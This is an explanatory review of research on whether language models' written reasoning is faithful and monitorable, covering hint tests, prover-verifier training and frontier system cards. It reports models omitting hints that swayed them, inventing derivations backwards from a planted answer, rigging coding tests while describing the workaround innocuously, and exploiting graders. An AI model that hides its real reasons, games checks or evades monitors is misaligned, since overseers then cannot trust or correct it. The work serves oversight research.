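Cutting the text removes information as well as reasoning. If someone deletes the sentence that gives the third side of the triangle, the answer may change only because the 13 is gone. *CRoS* (2026) reports that when developers rewarded models for being sensitive to such cuts, the models wrote shorter and less informative reasoning, which made their answers depend more on guessing. The score can therefore rise while the reasoning gets worse. Barez and colleagues add that edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change only because the input is unfamiliar.

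Another approach is to change the model's internal values and leave the text unchanged. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small models chains of two to six lookups among invented words. They ran each problem again with one fact altered, which changed the result of one step. Then they copied the internal values for that step into the original run and checked whether the answer changed to the one the altered step implied. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed this way in 76.9% of cases, compared with 88.2% when they edited the text of the same steps.

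They conclude that scores from text editing are upper limits. But their own figure may be too low, because they replaced the values at only one layer, and the model could still use the original word through earlier layers. Even changing the underlying fact in the same way changed the answer in only 83% of cases. Both methods indicate that this model used most of its written steps.

*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) trains a model to forget the content of a reasoning step, then checks whether the model's answer changes. People did not find the most influential steps especially plausible as explanations, which is a reason not to judge faithfulness by how convincing the text sounds.

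### Planting a hint

None of these edits can reveal a reason that the text leaves out. Researchers test for such omissions by planting a reason. They ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and count how often its reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early version of this test in 2023. They arranged the examples in their prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models justified the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

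In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six types of hint to test models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 open models, 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The share of reasoning texts that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, and averaged 69.7% over 10,276 changed answers. The share was 79.4% when the prompt said the answer came from unauthorised access to an answer key, 53.9% when it said a professor favoured the answer, and 35.5% when it said the model had chosen the answer before. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

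These percentages depend heavily on the test and on how the texts are classified, so they are not fixed properties of a model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Classifying the same texts a different way raised the overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's score from 68.3% to 98.9%. The experiments did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

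Which text a doctor sees also matters. Many reasoning models produce a long thinking text and then a separate, shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55.4% of cases only the thinking text acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither text did. Someone who read only the final answers would have seen no acknowledgment of the hint in about two thirds of these cases.

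Even when a model's written reasoning mentions a hint, that does not prove it describes the hint's effect correctly. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where an expert's supposed opinion made a model abandon a correct answer. The reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of a selected set. But the researchers failed in seven attempts to find a specific place in the network where the hint acted, so they could not check whether the reasoning described its influence accurately.

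### Whether an omitted hint makes the reasoning false

A hint that the text does not mention may not have mattered, because a model that is unsure between two options may switch after any small change to the prompt. In Young's experiment, the model switched to an answer in 650 of 5,976 runs (about 11%) when told it had chosen that answer before, and in 186 runs (about 3%) when the options were only reordered. If roughly 3% of runs switch by accident, and the text in those runs never mentions the hint, then the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about half of the runs where it changed the answer, not 35.5%. Chance could therefore explain part of the low figure, but not all.

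Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue instead that text that omits a hint can be incomplete without being false, because a short text cannot describe everything that happens in a large network. They tested this partly by generating many reasoning texts for the same question. With one small model and a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the hint was close to 90%. For hints hidden in the question's formatting or data, extra attempts made little difference in the small models.

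This shows that the model can sometimes mention the professor, but a doctor usually reads one text, not 16. If each text had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of the 16 mentioned it.

Their stronger evidence separates the hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer, given question *x* and reasoning *c*. If *x_h* is the question with the hint and *c_h* the reasoning that the model writes after seeing it, then

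$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

with both differences averaged over many questions.

Suppose the model gives "low risk" a probability of 10% without the consultant's remark. Adding the remark but keeping the original reasoning raises this to 25%, a direct effect of 15 percentage points. Leaving the remark out but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it gives 60%, an indirect effect of 50 points. In this case, the remark affects the answer mainly through the written reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the consultant.

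Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of the professor's hint in all three of their small models. This is good evidence that reasoning can affect the answer without mentioning the hint, but such reasoning is still incomplete. In the hospital example, the doctor would learn which readings led to "low risk", but not that the remark had led the model to select them.

Sometimes the written reasoning is misleading as well as incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a planted hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary derivation, but examining its internal values showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 and invented an intermediate result of 0.8. The final answer may well have depended on the written steps, but the hint had determined their content.

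A third reply is that hard tasks force the model to reason in the text, because it cannot finish them in its hidden layers alone. The results of Lanham and colleagues and of Jia and Mu support this. But Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found the opposite in a weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B, where the share of written steps that controlled the answer fell from 68% in problems with two lookups to 30% in problems with six. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement. Jia and Mu counted any wrong answer after a mistake, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane counted only the particular answer that the changed step implied. Even when a task forces the model to write out its calculations, the model can still leave out why it chose them.

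Combining automatic tests cannot yet establish whether a particular reasoning text is faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared several measures with human labels on 633 reasoning texts. When the model's answer was wrong, no measure identified the texts labeled unfaithful better than chance. The measures may fail on wrong answers, where people most need them, or the labelers may have treated bad reasoning as unfaithful reasoning. It is impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

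### Breaking the question into parts

Developers can also change the procedure so that the answer has to depend more on the written reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model split questions into smaller ones. For example, to find out whether two bands have the same number of members, the model can ask how many members each band has and then compare the numbers.

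The model broke questions into subquestions in two ways. In one, it wrote all the subquestions and answers in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate conversation that did not contain the original question. A misleading remark in the original question could then affect a subanswer only if the subquestion repeated it or the remark had influenced which subquestions the model asked.

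| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Answering the subquestions in separate conversations improved all three measures of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about four points. Keeping them in one text made the answer depend more on the reasoning, but also made the model easier to mislead, so more dependence on the text does not guarantee less hidden influence. The last row measures only how much the bias changed the answers, not whether the reasoning mentioned it. The final step still includes the original question, so the model can ignore the subanswers at that point.

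### Letting a program compute the answer

A stricter design removes the model from the last step altogether. Lanham and colleagues describe a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program and an ordinary interpreter runs it:

$$c\sim p(c\mid x),\qquad y=\text{run}(c)$$

The answer now depends on *x* only through *c*. For example, the program might add one point if the patient is over 65 and two if blood oxygen is below 90%, then return "high risk" for three points or more. A doctor can change a number, run the program again and see the exact effect.

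The design resembles a concept bottleneck model, with the language model as the encoder and the interpreter as a simple label predictor. The guarantee covers only the interpreter's step. The consultant's remark could lead the model to leave the oxygen rule out of the program, and the interpreter would still run it without error. In the extreme case, the model could compute the answer first and then write a one-line program that returns "low risk". That program would be a causally faithful explanation of the output, but the doctor could not learn from it how the model reached that answer.

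To check the translation, the hospital should compare every line of the program with the notes and its own medical rules. It should also remove the consultant's remark, generate the program several more times and see whether the program's rules change. The method works easily for a sum of risk points, but Young notes that it does not extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into a program. Whether a frail patient will cope at home is probably one of those questions.

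### What a pass and a failure mean

The hospital can also test the reasons the text does give. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors described as decisive in the reasoning and checking whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. If the stated reason for rating the patient low-risk was good oxygen, the tester lowers the oxygen reading and asks the model again.

The hospital should run each version of the prompt many times, both for this test and for planted hints, because a single changed answer is much weaker evidence than a difference across many runs. If the model answers "low risk" in 8 of 20 runs without the consultant's remark and in 17 of 20 with it, the remark probably affects the answer.

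| Test | Result that counts as a pass | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | The answer changes. | The model needed something in the missing text, perhaps only a number. | The missing text was not needed, though it may still be accurate. |
| Insert a mistake | The answer follows the mistake. | The answer depends on that step. | The model either did not use the step or corrected it. Only the rest of the text can help tell which. |
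| Paraphrase | Accuracy stays the same. | The benefit does not come from the exact wording. | The wording carried something useful, or the paraphrase lost a detail. |
| Replace with filler | The benefit of reasoning disappears. | The words matter, not only the extra computing time. | The model can do the task without readable steps. |
| Plant a hint | The reasoning acknowledges the hint. | The text disclosed this influence. It may omit others. | The text left out a cause, if repeated runs confirm that the hint mattered. The steps it does give may still have affected the answer. |
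| Change a stated reason | The answer changes as the text implies. | The stated reason matters in cases like this one. | The text overstated that reason, or another reason was enough on its own. |
| Run the reasoning as a program | The interpreter returns the reported answer. | The program fully determines the answer. | The reported answer did not come from the program. |

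## Judging proposals to oversee advanced AI through readable reasoning

A doctor who reads a model's chain of thought usually wants to know why the model rated one patient low-risk. The companies that build the most capable models also read this text to catch misconduct, such as a model rigging the tests that check its code. For that purpose, a reader, often a second model, only needs to be able to detect errors or misconduct from the text, even if the text doesn't fully describe the computation. Researchers call this property monitorability.

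*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a case where monitoring chains of thought might have helped. OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later said its monitoring system would probably have caught them, but the system was not running at the time.

### What each proposal constrains

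Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers keep models reasoning in text that people can read. The 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) restates the argument that today's models reason in ordinary language and have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so people can search it for an intention to misbehave. Developers could lose this opportunity by changing the training rewards or by switching to latent reasoning, where a model passes lists of numbers from step to step instead of words.

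Other researchers want to reward sound steps as well as right answers. If a model makes two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out, a reward for the answer alone gives it full marks, while a reward for each step does not. The method is expensive when people have to judge every step.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, can check. They aim for completeness, meaning that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. They also aim for soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one written to fool it.

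| Proposal | What the constraint acts on | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning in text | The route: long computations have to pass through words. | What the words say, and everything the model can do without writing. |
| Reward sound steps | The quality of each written step. | Whether the answer came from those steps. |
| Prover-verifier games | Whether a weaker checker can tell right solutions from wrong ones. | How the prover found the solution. |

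Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that a reader can verify a legible solution without knowing how the prover reasoned. This may be enough for a mathematical proof, because its validity does not depend on how it was found. But verifying a solution would not help a doctor find out that a consultant's remark had led the model to its answer.

The proposals can also conflict. Training that penalises certain content in the reasoning can teach a model to stop mentioning a behavior while continuing to do it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the original reasoning alone and training a second model to turn it into a readable proof.

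### What training for readability costs

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. They first trained one model, the prover, only to answer correctly. Its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The paper reports that people given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those of a less optimised model.

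The game has several rounds. In each round, the researchers train a verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then train the prover in two roles: a helpful one, in which it should write correct solutions, and a "sneaky" one, in which it should write wrong solutions that look right. Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. The reward that worked best was

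$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if }V'>0\text{ and the solution fits the role}\\-V' & \text{if }V'>0\text{ and it does not}\\-1 & \text{if }V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose the average score is 0.5. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 2 gets a reward of 1.5, and a wrong one with the same score gets −1.5. A correct solution that scores 0 gets −0.5, because the verifier rated it less convincing than average. The prover therefore loses reward for correct solutions that are hard to check, which probably explains part of the loss of accuracy.

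By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's. But the helpful prover had gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

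The method worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that a checker can be too weak. If so, the method may stop working once models are far enough ahead of the people checking them. Training also made the sneaky prover better at fooling people, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A developer who uses the method therefore also creates a model that is good at writing convincing wrong answers.

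Kim and Lee used two models to avoid losing accuracy when making solutions easier to verify. A solver learns only to answer correctly, and a translator rewrites its solution for the verifier. Accuracy was 57.0% for the solver and 56.9% after translation, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in roughly the original way. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful" because it gives the same answer as the solver, which it did in 99.8% of test cases. But Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies to the translation, which can describe steps the solver never took. The method keeps its accuracy because it no longer requires the readable text to be what produced the answer.

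The Chinese company DeepSeek tried a much simpler constraint. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, whose reward depended only on correct answers and on putting its reasoning between the right markers. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

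$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

DeepSeek rewarded its model for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. If English was the target and 900 of 1,000 words were in English, the reward was 0.9. DeepSeek reports that the reward slightly reduced performance, but it kept the reward because people prefer readable text. The result suggests that one kind of readability can be achieved with little loss in performance. But the reward measures only which language the words are in, so reasoning written entirely in English gets the full 1.0 even if it leaves out the decisive reason.

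DeepSeek did not use a learned model to grade R1-Zero's reasoning steps because it had found that models learn to exploit weaknesses in such graders during large-scale training. Anyone who wants to reward sound steps has to solve this problem, because a step that satisfies the grader may still be unsound.

### Unfaithful reasoning that is still informative

The best case for reading a model's reasoning even when it is imperfect comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR thinks of the text as a scratchpad, which should be most informative when the model needs it to do the task.

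Like earlier researchers, METR planted clues to hard questions, but it changed the test in two ways. The questions were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which the models could not guess. The 131 clues also varied in difficulty. Some gave the answer directly, while others required a calculation that the model could not do without writing it out.

METR also used a looser standard of faithfulness, which counted reasoning as faithful if it either showed every major step or acknowledged the clue. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is false, but readers can see the calculation, so this reasoning counts as faithful.

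METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed to write out its reasoning to use the clue, and found only three that plausibly failed this standard. Under the stricter standard, which requires the text to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

METR then gave another model, o3, the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. The second model detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that did not. Even when the clue needed no written work, it detected about 99% of the runs that used one.

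A monitor this accurate can still raise mostly false alarms. If one run in 1,000 involved misconduct, 100,000 runs would include 100 with misconduct, and the monitor would catch about 99 of them. It would also flag about 3,800 of the other runs, so only about one flag in 39 would be correct. A company could still use the monitor to choose which runs people should examine, but not to accuse a model of misconduct.

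The task may also have made detection easier than it would be elsewhere. When a model correctly answers a very hard problem without a proper derivation, the gap is easy to notice. A paragraph that calls a patient low-risk has no such gap, even if the model wrote it because of the consultant's remark. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

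### Whether frontier models are staying readable

METR's strongest result covers only work that a model cannot do without reasoning in text, and that category shrank in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models when it cannot reason in text. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can do this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer this mode to customers, but the ability also matters in ordinary use, because a model that can work without writing has less need to write down its reasons.

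The system card also compares Astra's monitorability with that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, such as whether it cheated on a coding task or whether a hint influenced its answer. The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

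Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of text when the monitor could read only the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three possible explanations for a low score. The reasoning may lack the necessary information, it may contain the information in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misinterpret information that is clear. OpenAI found examples of all three.

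- Missing information was the main cause. Astra wrote less than Sol and more often wrote almost nothing. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.
- Some wording was unclear. On coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol more openly described bypassing the rule.
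- The monitor sometimes made mistakes. For instance, it suspected Sol of cheating because the reasoning mentioned tricks that Sol had tried and then removed.

On several tests the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more. Astra's final answers also mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so on that test someone reading the answers would have learned something missing from the reasoning. But a monitor that saw everything still did worse with Astra than with Sol at most of the lengths tested.

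OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because its tests indicated that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, a monitor raised 34 flags for severe misconduct by Astra and 73 for Sol. Part of that drop could be misconduct that the monitor missed because Astra is harder to monitor. The effect is probably small for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI says are usually obvious without the reasoning. It could be larger for subtle misconduct, such as deliberately poor work that looks like an honest mistake.

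Other companies report similar trends. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging compared to past models", although its reasoning remains legible and informative. They add that Anthropic has raised similar concerns, especially about its most powerful models. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's safety team writes that it is preparing for scenarios where chains of thought can no longer be monitored. The companies use different tests, so these reports do not show whose models are easiest to monitor.

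The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models directly for monitorability improved it, whether or not it had previously degraded. The paper leaves open whether the gains survive further training.

### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability

Li and colleagues argued in November 2026 that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. They distinguish four properties.

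- Reasoning visibility: someone outside the model can see the reasoning.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the text reflects the computation that produced the output.
- Behavioral monitorability: a particular monitor detects a particular behavior better than a simple baseline does, on new cases.
- Mechanistic localizability: researchers can find a compact part of the network and change the behavior predictably by altering it.

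In an experiment meant to show that a monitor can fail for reasons other than unfaithful reasoning, a small DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. Removing an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answers. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but its grades matched those of human experts only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case the jury unanimously accepted an explanation of a memory error that could not occur.

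For the opposite case, Li and colleagues reused the questions in which an expert's supposed opinion had changed the model's answer. A monitor classified all 22 test cases correctly, although the researchers could not establish that the reasoning was faithful. But a rule that used only the final answer also classified all 22 correctly, so this result provides little evidence about how useful the reasoning was.

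Their conclusion is right, but METR's study supports its second half better. METR's monitor detected clues from reasoning that often did not mention them, so it clearly succeeded without strict faithfulness. The security study shows that a monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant information. It does not quite show a monitor failing on faithful reasoning, because the evidence that the reasoning was faithful is weak.

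Li and colleagues ask researchers to attach a licensing statement to every claim about oversight. "Licensing" means that the evidence justifies a conclusion. The statement names the property, identifies the text the researchers examined, and marks each link from the model to the monitor as supported, unsupported or assumed. The evidence does not license a conclusion that needs an unsupported link. If a conclusion needs an assumed link but no unsupported one, the license is conditional.

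The table applies this to the claim in OpenAI's system card that chain of thought "generally gives us a window into the model's internal reasoning".

| Part of the statement | Entry for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Property | Two at once: the text reflects the computation, and a monitor can use it. |
| Text examined | Raw reasoning, in tests that did not encourage the model to evade monitoring. |
| Link from model to reasoning | Tested, unsupported as a general claim. The patient's opinion shifted answers while the text gave an independent-looking justification. |
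| Link from reasoning to output | Assumed. The tests do not edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. |
| Link from reasoning and output to monitor | Tested, supported on average. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. |
| Not licensed | Telling a doctor that the text shows how Astra reached its answer. |
| Conditionally licensed | Treating the answer as based on the stated reasoning. |
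| Licensed | Using a monitor that reads the reasoning to flag behavior like that in the tests. |

The labels are rather coarse. "Unsupported" covers a text that omits one influence in a hundred as well as one that omits most of them, so a useful statement would give a rate with each label. The license also covers only the text that OpenAI examined. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave outside users of GPT-5.5 only summaries of the model's reasoning. A summary can leave out hesitations and changes of mind, so a hospital that receives one cannot assume that OpenAI's results apply to the summary.

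### Questions for a developer

Davies and Bearman say monitoring depends on five conditions: the model needs written reasoning for complex work, people can read that reasoning, it is faithful, the monitor catches harmful behavior, and reading the reasoning adds something beyond watching the model's actions. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each leave out at least one of the five corresponding measurements, but that each measurement has been published by at least one leading developer. A customer or regulator can therefore reasonably ask for all five, along with some details needed to interpret them.

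1. What can the model do without writing anything? *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that a developer who relies on this kind of monitoring must show that the model could not cause a catastrophe this way.
2. Can the model carry its reasoning from one step to the next by any route other than text, and may qualified outsiders check the design?
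3. Do users and outside testers see the raw reasoning or a summary, and which of them did the developer test? Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, could not compare it with Sol on some measures because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.
4. Did any part of training reward or penalise what the model wrote in its reasoning?
5. How well can people follow the reasoning, and how did the developer measure this? The share of words in one language is not enough.
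6. When the developer changed something that altered the answer, how often did the reasoning reveal it? The figure should include runs in which the model wrote little or nothing.
7. How much misconduct does the monitor catch on new cases, and how many false alarms would it raise for each real case at the rate of misconduct the developer expects?
8. How well does the same monitor do without the reasoning? If it does equally well, as the simple rule did in Li and colleagues' test, the reasoning is not contributing to oversight.
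9. How far would these figures have to fall before the developer withheld a model? OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, so a customer should ask what the limit is.
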